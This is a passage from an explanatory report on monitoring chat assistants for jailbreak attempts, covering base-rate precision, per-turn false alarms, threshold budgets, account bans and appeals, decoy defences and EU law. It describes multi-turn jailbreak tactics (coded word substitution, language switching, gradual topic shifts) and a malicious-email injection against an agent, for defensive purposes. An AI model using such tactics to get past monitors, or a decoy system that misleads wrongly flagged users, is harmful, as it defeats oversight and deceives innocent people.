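- Look at the raw scores. In one of Pramod and colleagues' runs, a model used up its word limit on preliminary reasoning and never stated a score, so the software recorded the minimum almost every time. The AUROC dropped from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of different scores fell from 303 to 10. Counting the different scores takes a few seconds and needs no labels.

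## Setting the alarm threshold when attackers are rare

The rarer attackers are, the stricter the alarm threshold has to be. Axelsson (1999) warns in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a rule loose enough to catch every intrusion can also flag harmless activity.

### The base-rate problem

People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how common the problem is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The classic account in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of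 being ill.

Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are attempted intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are right. For two-thirds to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. He also cites studies of power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

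The same calculation works for chat sessions. If *p* is the prevalence,

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a day, 100 of them adversarial, and flags every session that produces three quick warnings, the pattern Predictable Dialogs reported. Suppose the rule catches all 100 adversarial sessions and also flags 2% of the ordinary ones. These figures are all invented, and perfect recall is optimistic. The rule then flags 100 adversarial sessions and 1,998 ordinary ones, so its precision is 4.8%. For at least half the flags to be correct, the rule could flag no more than 100 of the 99,900 ordinary sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

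The next table gives the precision for other combinations, still with every attacker caught.

| False-positive rate | Precision if 1% of sessions are adversarial | If 0.10% are | If 0.01% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 34% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

When attackers are rare, half the flags are correct if the false-positive rate roughly equals prevalence times recall. Better recall can't make up for a high false-positive rate. Raising recall from 50% to 100% at most doubles precision, while cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% raises precision about tenfold in the middle column.

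An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can't tell which column applies. The 0.10% used here is only an example. The toxicity rule from Creo and colleagues marked the user as toxic in about 5% of conversations, but that rule is too rough a proxy for jailbreaking to estimate the prevalence on any particular service.

### Published results at a realistic prevalence

DeepContext's precision of 0.86 comes from a test set in which 210 of 1,010 conversations (21%) were attacks, probably a far larger share than in most real traffic. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but their figures imply one:

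- A recall of 0.83 on 210 attacks means about 174 correct flags.
- If those are 86% of all flags, there were about 203 flags, and about 28 were false.
- 28 false flags on 800 harmless conversations is a false-positive rate of about 3.5%.

With one attack per 1,000 sessions, a service with 100,000 sessions a day would get 83 correct flags and about 3,500 false ones. Precision would fall from 86% to about 2%. This calculation assumes that the monitor would behave the same way on real traffic. Sampling error alone doesn't change the result much. With 28 false flags in 800, the true false-positive rate is probably between 2.4% and 5.0%, which gives a precision between 1.6% and 3.3%.

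F1 scores have the same problem because they depend on precision. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on single prompts, most of them malicious. StruQ, a defence against instructions hidden in data, had the highest F1 in the paper's table, 0.880, but it flagged 73% of the harmless prompts. As Hassan and colleagues point out, a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.886. At a prevalence of 0.10%, that detector's F1 would be 0.002.

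Detectors can also rank differently when attacks are rare. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, had an F1 of only 0.717 in the same test, with a recall of 57% and a false-positive rate of 6.8%. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of about 8, compared with 1.3 for StruQ. If one prompt in 1,000 were malicious, about 0.8% of ShieldGemma's flags would be right, compared with about 0.1% of StruQ's. Both precisions are too low for most purposes, but an operator who chose by F1 would have picked StruQ, which has the lower precision.

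Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason. But their 10% limit on the false-positive rate is far too high for a service where attackers are rare. With 100 attackers in 100,000 daily sessions, a monitor within that limit could raise 9,990 false flags a day.

### How false alarms build up over a session

A false-positive rate can refer to a message, a turn or a whole session, and the difference is large if any single turn can flag the session. If each turn of an ordinary session has an independent chance *q* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* turns is

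1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a detector checks every turn with a false-positive rate of *q* = 1%, and its errors are independent across turns, it wrongly flags 4.9% of benign conversations within five turns, 9.6% within ten and 18.2% within twenty. An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% for ten-turn sessions needs a rate of about 0.01% per turn. The extra false alarms fall mostly on people who have long conversations, who may be the service's most regular users.

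In practice, false alarms on different turns of a session aren't independent. If the same 1% of users triggered a false alarm on every turn and nobody else ever did, the false alarm rate per session would stay at 1%. Most services probably fall between 1% and 9.6%, so the operator has to measure the rate over whole sessions.

Hassan and colleagues tested detectors on 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks. They ran each detector once on the whole conversation and also separately on every turn, where one bad turn was enough to flag the conversation. Judging by turn raised the false-positive rate of OpenAI's Moderation API from 6.2% to 23.9%, and that of ShieldGemma from 10.0% to 19.6%. Recall also rose, from 11% to 29% for OpenAI's detector and from 17% to 23% for ShieldGemma. But the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from 1.8 to 1.2 for OpenAI's detector and from 1.7 to 1.1 for ShieldGemma,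 so a flag was almost no evidence that the user was an attacker. The two methods also differ in how much context the detector sees, so the extra chances for an alarm may not explain the whole change.

### Using history to reduce false alarms

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, kept the rule that any turn can flag a conversation and changed only the detector's input. Their detector, JDPI, turns text into an embedding and compares it with harmful and harmless prototypes, each the centre of a cluster of known examples. It measures the distance to the nearest prototype of each kind. The score is higher when the text is closer to the harmful prototype relative to the harmless one.

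They replayed 896 conversations from TomGibbs, a public collection of attacks in which the user replaces words according to a code and spreads the instructions over several messages. The collection also includes "semi-benign" conversations, which contain harmful or toxic words but have a harmless goal, and "completely benign" ones, which are harmless and don't contain such words. JDPI read either the newest user message alone or all the user's messages so far.

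| Type of conversation | Number | Flagged, newest message only | Flagged, with history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 568 | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Semi-benign | 160 | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Completely benign | 168 | 28.6% | 0% |
| All harmless | 328 | 51.2% | 22.0% |

Giving the detector the conversation history cut the false-positive rate from 51% to 22% and slightly improved recall. A stricter threshold would normally have lowered both, so the history itself improved detection. All 72 remaining false alarms were semi-benign conversations. The detector still reacted to vocabulary in nearly half of them, even when it could see the user's earlier requests.

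Qiu and Li refined the model in five rounds, and history reduced false alarms after every round, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one version of the model. But the false alarm rate with history ranged from 18% to 38% across rounds, so the 22% from the last round is less dependable than the finding that history reduces false alarms.

Repeated decisions still raised the false alarm rate. When JDPI judged each request once, as a single complete message, it wrongly flagged 11.0% of the harmless ones. Replaying the conversations turn by turn, with history, doubled that rate. The rate for a standard classifier using the same embeddings rose from 10.7% to 100%, because it flagged every conversation with or without history. Qiu and Li had chosen both thresholds on complete requests and then applied them to unfinished conversations. An operator should choose the threshold from a turn-by-turn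 replay.

These false-positive rates do not carry over to ordinary traffic, where half the harmless conversations are unlikely to contain harmful vocabulary. If one ordinary session in fifty were like the semi-benign group, and JDPI flagged 45% of those and none of the rest, its false-positive rate would be 0.9%. The weakest part of that estimate is the assumption that JDPI would flag none of the rest, because even with no false alarms in 168 conversations, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 1.8%.

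### Measuring a low false-positive rate

If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent ordinary sessions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 800 sessions, this chance is 5% when *f* is 0.37%, so 0.37% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate. At that rate, the invented service would have about 370 false alarms a day. Even if the monitor caught every attacker, only about one flag in five would be correct.

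| Ordinary sessions tested, with no false alarms | Highest rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 168 | 1.8% |
| 800 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives nearly the same answers. Fifty sessions from one person aren't fifty independent tests, so it is better to sample accounts and then take one session from each.

Researchers rarely have 30,000 realistic harmless conversations, but a busy service may handle that many in a few hours. The operator can run the monitor on live traffic and record its flags without acting on them. The operator doesn't have to label all the sessions, because when false flags greatly outnumber attackers, the share of sessions flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. In the three-warning example, the rule flags 2.10% of all sessions and 2.00% of ordinary ones.

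The two rates differ by a larger factor as the monitor improves. With 100 correct flags and 100 false ones, the rule would flag 0.2% of all sessions but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. The operator then needs people to review the flagged sessions, or a random sample of them, and count the ordinary ones. Suppose reviewers read a random 300 of the 2,098 flagged sessions in the earlier example and find 14 attackers. That suggests about 98 attackers among all the flags, although with such a small sample anything from 60 to 160 is plausible. The other 2,000 or so flags are false, which again means that the rule flags about 2% of ordinary sessions.

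The number of attackers found this way also gives a minimum for the prevalence, since it leaves out attackers the monitor missed. Subtracting the expected number of false flags from the total number of flags is an unreliable way to estimate prevalence without reading any sessions, because a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the operator assumed a rate of 1.9%, the same 2,098 flags would seem to include 200 attackers, and at 2.1% they would seem to include none.

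The estimate needs repeating whenever the assistant, the checks or the kind of customer changes. For example, a new feature that often fails could suddenly double the number of ordinary sessions with three warnings.

### Rates from Anthropic's live traffic

To test classifiers that try to stop jailbreaks of its Claude models, Anthropic ran them on 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional classifiers*, describes the increase as not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

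The next version refused 0.05% of production traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which compares refusals in the first week after each system went live. The new version judges the model's replies in the context of the conversation and works in two stages. A low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

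These are refusal rates, not false-positive rates, because some of the refused requests were presumably real attacks. But a system that refuses 0.05% of all requests can't be wrongly refusing much more than 0.05% of the ordinary ones. That is well below the 2% in the three-warning example and suggests that very low false-positive rates are possible at scale.

Such a low rate can also mean that a monitor misses many attackers. A monitor that flagged 0.05% of sessions on the invented service would raise 50 flags a day, so it could catch at most half of the 100 attackers. Anthropic's figures don't include the number of attacks in the traffic, so we can't tell whether its classifiers miss many of them. Those classifiers also have a different task, which is to stop exchanges that could give a user dangerous help. An operator looking for hostile users from their first few messages has less evidence.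 If a rate is per exchange instead of per session, false alarms build up as sessions get longer, as before. At 0.05% per exchange, up to 0.5% of ten-exchange sessions would contain a refusal.

### Choosing a threshold from a budget of flags

An operator who can't estimate the prevalence can still choose a threshold by deciding how many flags a day the service can handle. This requires no labels or assumptions about attackers. Suppose the service has 100,000 sessions a day and can handle 200 flags. The operator replays a recent week of traffic, records the highest score in each session, and sets the threshold at the score that about 1,400 sessions reached, or 200 a day.

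Labels help to show what the budget buys. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Attackers flagged | Ordinary users flagged | Flags per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 500 | 580 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 | 5% |

The budget of 200 gives a threshold of 0.8, which misses 40 of the 100 attackers. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch 20 more attackers but add 380 flags, of which only about one in nineteen would be correct. Lowering it again to 0.6 would add about 100 flags for each extra attacker caught. An operator considering a larger budget should look at the precision of the added flags alone, because the average precision across all flags is higher.

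A limit on the false-positive rate works in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers* tested combinations of thresholds for its input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three false-positive limits: 0.5 extra percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, 5% on single WildChat messages, and 5 extra percentage points on OR-Bench, a test of whether systems refuse harmless requests. Using several limits keeps a good average from hiding a high error rate in one group. But at a fixed rate, doubling the traffic still doubles the number of flags to handle.

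Early warning needs a threshold that is already in place when a session starts. The operator can't flag the 200 highest-scoring sessions each day, because nobody knows which those are until the day is over. With a preset threshold, the number of flags will vary, and it should rise during a wave of attacks. If the operator resets the threshold every week to match the latest traffic, an attacker could push it up by sending many strange sessions. It is safer to check why flags have increased before raising the threshold.

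A second check can catch more attackers within the same budget. Suppose the three-warning rule passes its 2,098 sessions to a stronger classifier, which keeps 90% of the attackers and 5% of the ordinary users. About 90 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, which fits the budget and gives a precision of 47%. The 5% has to come from a test on ordinary sessions that the first rule flagged. These look most like attacks, so the classifier will probably make more mistakes on them than on random traffic.

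Waiting for more evidence has a similar effect. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that after one alarm from a good detector, a user may still be more likely to be innocent than hostile, and it analyses policies of waiting before responding. In the three-warning example, where a flag has a likelihood ratio of 50, one flag raises the probability of an attack from 0.10% to 4.8%, and a second, independent flag would raise it to 71%. But the second flag may come too late to stop a fast attack.

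## Responding to a flag and counting the cost of false ones

If 0.10% of users are adversarial, a user flagged by the three-warning rule still has about a 95% chance of being innocent. An operator who acts on these flags will mostly affect innocent users, so the harm to them matters as much as the number of attacks stopped.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

False flags are unlikely to fall evenly, because many of the warning signs are also habits of particular groups.

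| Group | What a monitor may react to | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who write short or imprecise openers | A vague first message, then a sudden change of direction | Inferred |
| People writing in a second language | Unusual phrasing, rewording, switching languages | Inferred |
| New users exploring features | Questions about tools and limits, requests the system can't meet | Inferred |
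| Developers testing tools | Function calls, pasted code, very fast messages | False positives reported, but no rate |
| Security researchers and students | The vocabulary of attacks | Measured only on synthetic conversations |

The first three rows are inferred from the warning signs and are not based on measured error rates. In the second row, for example, Albrethsen and colleagues describe attackers who switch languages partway through a conversation to hide what they want. Bilingual people also switch, often because they know a technical term in only one language. A monitor that treated switching as suspicious would flag some of them, but how many is unknown.

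DeepContext's results give a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate for developers. It reports few false positives in complex function-calling conversations, and 200 of the 800 harmless conversations in its test involved function calls. The published figures imply about 28 false flags in total. Even if all of them fell on function-calling conversations, the rate for that group would be 14%, and it was probably lower. The best figure for security work is from TurnGate, which blocked 16.6% of harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, but those conversations were generated by a program.

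When attackers are rare, the share of sessions flagged approximates the false-positive rate, so an operator can also use it to compare groups without labelling any sessions. Suppose 10% of ordinary sessions come from people writing in a second language, and a monitor wrongly flags 2% of all ordinary sessions. If it flags 6% of the second-language sessions, it flags only about 1.6% of the rest, and second-language writers receive 30% of the false flags. These figures are invented, but an operator could calculate the real ones from language settings and account ages.

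### What a false flag costs

A mistaken flag does the least harm when it leads only to a refused answer or an extra question. A refusal in the middle of a task does more harm, especially if an agent has already made half the changes the user asked for. Losing an account can also mean losing saved conversations and access to paid tools. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can log in to export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what they can export depending on the violation.

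The online post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* describes what a ban can do to a business. The organisation's administrators could not see its usage or billing, because the ban covered their email addresses. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban, but the post says "we can't know and can't avoid it". This is one customer's unverified account, and Anthropic may have had a good reason for the ban. But the account shows how an unexplained penalty could lead people to censor themselves. A farmer who suspects that fertiliser is a dangerous word may stop asking about it, and the operator's logs would not show the missing questions.

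A flag can also expose private text. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that its team may review flagged content. A mistaken automated flag may therefore lead a stranger to read a user's description of an illness or a contract the user pasted in. Even a flag that only creates a record exposes the text if someone later opens the record.

Small error rates add up for regular users. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sessions at random, someone who starts one session a day has a 45% chance of at least one flag within 30 days. In practice, false flags would cluster on some users, so fewer people would be flagged, but those people would be flagged repeatedly. An operator that suspended accounts after a single flag would soon lose many of its most regular customers.

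Operators also pay for support staff and refunds, and they lose business. Companies that build a chatbot on another developer's model face an additional risk. Anthropic warns these customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds, so a few hostile visitors could count against the company. This gives the company a reason to be stricter with its own users.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

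Anthropic publishes counts that give some idea of how often developers reverse their decisions, most recently in the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
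| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the number of bans in late 2025 comes from the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figures for appeals and reversals in late 2025 are second-hand, from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about twenty-five-fold. Some of the additional bans may not involve hostile users, because the total includes accounts from unsupported regions and other breaches of the terms of service. The reversal rate could have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, because it became more willing to correct them, or because the mix of bans changed.

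Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned a number of bans equal to 0.37% of that total. That is not its error rate, because the number of users who appealed was only about 3.5% of the number banned. Some of the others may have accepted the ban, opened a new account or never learned that they could appeal. If all bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, since people who think a ban is wrong have more reason to appeal, and many banned accounts may have belonged to automated scripts. A better estimate would require reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those that weren't appealed.

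None of this gives a false-positive rate either, which would need the number of ordinary accounts that Anthropic did not ban.

Appeals averaged about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026. At an assumed ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 46 people working eight-hour days. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are slower than normal, so a wrongly banned user may wait some time.

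OpenAI's figures are hard to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* lists child-safety reports and government requests for the same six months, but no total for bans or appeals. In its EU data, OpenAI includes warnings in the category for suspensions of service, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the figure for that category is higher than the number of people locked out.

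### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule compares the cost of acting against an innocent user with the cost of missing an attack. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged user is hostile. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed attack does 50 units of harm and a wrongful suspension does 1. Suspending a user is then worthwhile when the probability that they are an attacker is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a confirmation prompt does 0.05 units of harm to an innocent user, showing it is worthwhile when that probability is above 0.05/50.05, or about 0.1%. All these harm values are invented.

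A session flagged by the three-warning rule has a 4.8% chance of being hostile, which is above the 2% limit. Under these assumptions, the operator should suspend all 2,098 flagged sessions a day. That would do 1,998 units of harm to 1,998 innocent users and prevent 100 attacks that would have done 5,000. But the 1 unit of harm assigned to a wrongful suspension is a guess. If it were 3, the limit would rise to 5.7% and the operator should suspend none of the sessions.

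Operators probably can't measure the harm from false flags and missed attacks precisely enough to settle when to act on a flag. A suspension hardly affects someone trying a free chatbot for fun, but it could stop a small firm's work for a week. The harm from a missed attack varies even more. A bakery's bot might give away a customer's phone number, while a general assistant might help someone make a weapon. An operator could estimate the harm of each forbidden result separately, then check whether the decision changes when each estimate is tripled or divided by three. If it does, the formula is not much help in making the decision.

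The rule also assumes that the response stops every attack and that the only alternative is to do nothing. Both assumptions often fail. If a confirmation prompt stops only one attack in ten, its limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The next table compares several responses, again with invented figures, and a missed attack counts as 50 units. The last three columns give the average cost per session at different probabilities that the user is hostile.

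| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Attacks stopped | At 1% | At 4.8% | At 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 2.38 | 10.00 |
| Confirmation prompt | 0.05 | 10% | 0.50 | 2.19 | 9.04 |
| Stricter filters | 0.20 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.91 | 3.16 |
| Suspension | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

At 4.8%, suspension is much better than doing nothing but slightly worse than stricter filters. An operator who compared it only with doing nothing would suspend people unnecessarily. The advantage of suspension in the last column also depends on the assumption that it stops every attack, but an attacker may open another account.

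The formula needs a real probability as well, and a raw session score is not one.

### Responses that an operator can undo

When the costs are this uncertain, an operator can at least favour responses that are easy to reverse.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | How far the operator can undo it | What a hostile user can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record only | Some privacy | Delete the record | Everything |
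| Ask a clarifying question | A little time | Little to undo | Give a false answer |
| Confirm tool use | A click or a short wait | Remove the prompt | Approve it, if the prompt goes to them |
| Apply stricter filters | Some legitimate answers | Restore the normal filters | Reword, or start elsewhere |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Quality | Restore the model, but not the work it did badly | Get whatever the weaker model knows |
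| Divert to a decoy | True answers, without knowing it | Little, if the user has acted on a false one | Notice and start again |
| Suspend | Access | Restore access, but not the lost time | Open another account |

A good assistant would often ask a clarifying question even without a flag. The answer also gives the monitor more evidence, though an attacker can lie.

Whether a confirmation prompt helps depends on who receives it. It can protect an innocent user whose agent has read a malicious email, because the user sees the strange action and can refuse it. A user who is the attacker will approve their own request. In the repair-firm example, the prompt about emailing the customer list would have to go to the firm's owner, who would not want a prompt for every booking.

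Albrethsen and colleagues suggest adding "adaptive friction" as a session's score approaches the alarm threshold. The operator could reduce what the system is allowed to do, close off sensitive databases or require a person to verify an action, without ending the session. They list this as future research and have not tested it. A gradual response would avoid treating scores just below and above the threshold, such as 0.79 and 0.81, completely differently, but each step still needs its own test of how many attacks it stops.

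Switching to a weaker model keeps the conversation going, but the weaker model is not necessarily safer. It may lack dangerous knowledge, or it may be easier to manipulate. The small models that Salmani and Lewis tested gave many unsafe replies as conversations went on. The operator therefore has to test the fallback model against attacks too. The operator should also tell users about the switch, since a programmer who does not know about it may trust code from a model that makes more mistakes.

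With verified access, a security researcher might prove in advance who they are and whom they work for, and the operator would then allow requests that it refuses to strangers. Verification also lowers the probability that a session is hostile before any flag appears. If only one verified session in 100,000 were hostile (an invented figure), a flag with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability to just 0.05%, too low for suspension under the rule above. But verification would do little against a stolen account, and it would favour people with an employer to vouch for them over students and independent researchers, who do some of the same work.

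### Diverting suspected attackers to a decoy

A decoy keeps a suspected attacker talking without giving them anything useful. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, built one from four language-model agents with different instructions:

1. The Threat Interceptor waits before answering and then replies vaguely. Its delays grow as the attack develops.
2. The Misdirection Controller gives answers that look like progress but contain nothing the attacker can use.
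3. The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and looks for known attack patterns.
4. The System Harmonizer combines their results and decides how strongly to respond.

The instructions tell the agents to answer harmless questions normally. Tests of the system used 100 attacks of 3 to 10 turns, which followed seven strategies such as role play and gradual changes of topic. Automated judges rated how harmful each answer was, because the usual method of looking for phrases such as "sorry" can't recognise a misleading answer as a successful defence.

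| Model under attack | Attacks that succeeded with HoneyTrap | With the best of four other defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.4% | 26.4% |

HoneyTrap had the lowest average for every model. But with only 100 attacks, its advantage on GPT-3.5 Turbo was about five conversations, and all four models date from 2023 or 2024.

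The evidence on innocent users is much weaker. Li and colleagues claim that HoneyTrap wastes attackers' resources without affecting harmless queries, but their 100 harmless conversations extend standard tasks in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, and few are likely to resemble an attack. The paper's own examples show how similar harmless and adversarial requests can be. It classes a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as harmless. In its example of an attack, the user works towards a false article about a president's drug addiction, partly by asking whether politicians should face investigation for substance abuse. A journalist could make the harmless request and also ask the question about investigations.

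If the system misjudged that journalist, it would give vague or misleading answers while pretending to help. After a refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Someone who receives a decoy sees no reason to appeal, so the operator would not hear about the mistake. They may also act on what they read, which could be dangerous if they asked about a medicine. Using a decoy therefore requires much stronger evidence than showing a confirmation prompt, even though a decoy leaves the account open.

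### Limiting permissions instead of guessing intent

Predictable Dialogs says the session it treated as an attack failed because access to tools required explicit permission. The company put the user on a watch list afterwards, so even if the user was hostile, its suspicions did not stop them. If the user was an ordinary shopkeeper, the permission requirement did little harm. Only the watch list depended on a guess about the user.

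One session with no confirmed attack can't show how well permission limits work in general, but the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on that session. An operator can often be certain whether an account is allowed to perform an action, but can still only guess at the user's intent after several turns.

In the repair-firm example, if customers can read only their own bookings and the assistant can email only the account holder, the hostile user can't obtain or send the list of other customers. The innocent user still gets a booking, a confirmation and an invoice. Neither result depends on a session score, the prevalence of attackers or an alarm threshold. The limits also apply from the first turn, so there is no detection delay.

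The cost calculation supports the same conclusion. With the earlier figures, a confirmation prompt that stopped every attack would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.0999%. The assumed prevalence is 0.10%, so the operator should show the prompt in every session, flagged or not. The operator does not need to identify suspicious people before using a safeguard that cheap and effective. The result changes if the prompt stops fewer attacks, or if people see it so often that they approve it without reading.

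Limiting an assistant's permissions can't prevent harm that comes from the text of an answer, such as instructions for a weapon. It also doesn't stop someone from misusing access they legitimately have, as when an employee who may read customer records asks the assistant to summarise them for a competitor. Operators still need some monitoring for these cases. For tools, however, they should first remove permissions the assistant doesn't need, which also reduces what the monitor has to check.

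### Watch lists that feed themselves

A watch list becomes unreliable when the operator checks the people on it more strictly than everyone else. Those people then receive more warnings even if their behaviour has not changed, and the new warnings keep them on the list.

As an invented example, suppose an ordinary user has a 0.5% chance of a warning in each session under the normal check and a 10% chance under the strict one, and that warnings occur independently. The operator removes people from the list after twenty sessions in a row without a warning. Under the normal check, 90% of ordinary users would leave after their first twenty sessions, compared with only 12% under the strict check, where the average stay would be 72 sessions.

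The list would also appear to work. The people on it would set off warnings twenty times as often as other users, and a manager might take this as proof that they are dangerous, even though everyone on the list in this example is innocent.

Stricter filters can also make users' behaviour look worse. They refuse more requests, and Kireyev found that users often retry or escalate after a refusal. If the monitor counts those reactions as new warning signs, it is partly measuring the effect of the filters.

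The operator can break the loop by renewing a listing only on warnings that the normal check would also have raised. It can store warnings from the strict check separately for reviewers. It can also leave a random sample of listed users on the normal check. If these users trigger no more warnings than unlisted users, the list has little value.

A false flag can also increase later penalties. OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when it decides on an enforcement action. In its 2024 transparency data for the EU, it listed the user's track record as a factor, with responses ranging from disabling a shared link to terminating the account. This is reasonable if the history is accurate, but if an earlier flag was false and nobody corrected it, the next one will look like a second offence. Operators can avoid this by counting only violations that a person has confirmed.

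Every listing should also have an expiry date, because old evidence becomes less relevant. Suppose a flag starts with a likelihood ratio of 50 and the ratio halves each month. The probability of hostility falls from 4.8% to 2.4% after one month and 1.2% after two. It drops below the 2% limit for suspension during the second month, so a suspension based on that flag alone should end then. A milder response has a lower limit and could last longer. The monthly halving is an assumption, but operators can test it by checking how often users who made a confirmed attack try again after one, two or six months.

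### Notice and appeal

Users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. A useful notice would state the restriction, the rule and conversation behind it, when it ends, how to appeal, and whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

OpenAI's policy is looser. When it acts on a user's content or activity, it "may" notify them with details and reasons. Users can appeal by email or through support. Anthropic provides an appeal form, which banned users can reach only by logging in with the banned account. Users who think a warning was a mistake can email the company. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

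The usual objection to detailed notices, that they teach attackers what to avoid, is reasonable for exact thresholds and the wording of detection rules. It is weaker for the general category of a violation, which an attacker can often work out by trying different requests. The operator could tell a user that the problem was a request for other people's data, and point to the conversation, without revealing the session score. A customer would then know enough to explain that they were asking about their own family's bookings.

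A successful appeal should also clear the false flag from the user's history. If the operator only restores the account, the user remains closer to the next penalty than they should be.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws are particularly relevant to automated restrictions. One is the General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Asking a clarifying question is very unlikely to count as a significant effect, but closing an account that someone needs for work might, especially if they can't easily replace it.

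The Digital Services Act is more specific about accounts, but its obligations depend on the kind of service. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an unofficial copy of the law, these services must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend or terminate an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks the terms. This wording fits suspensions based on the content of a user's messages better than those based on typing speed.

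Article 20 adds a complaints procedure for online platforms, a narrower group within hosting services. According to Prighter's copy of the text, if a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify the measure, the platform must reverse the measure without undue delay. The platform must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and can't make those decisions solely by automated means.

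Whether these articles cover a private conversation with a chatbot is disputed. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom chatbots (GPTs) they build. On their reading, it combines a search engine with elements of an online platform. They acknowledge that the law does not clearly assign search engines to any of its three categories of service, and that scholars have not agreed on one.

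On 31 August 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It has until January 2027 to meet additional obligations, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the general obligations for online platforms and search engines already applied to ChatGPT, and quotes the Commission calling it a "hybrid service".

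That description does not settle the status of ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat interface does not always search the web and that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if they are right, that duty would not by itself require OpenAI to explain each suspension.

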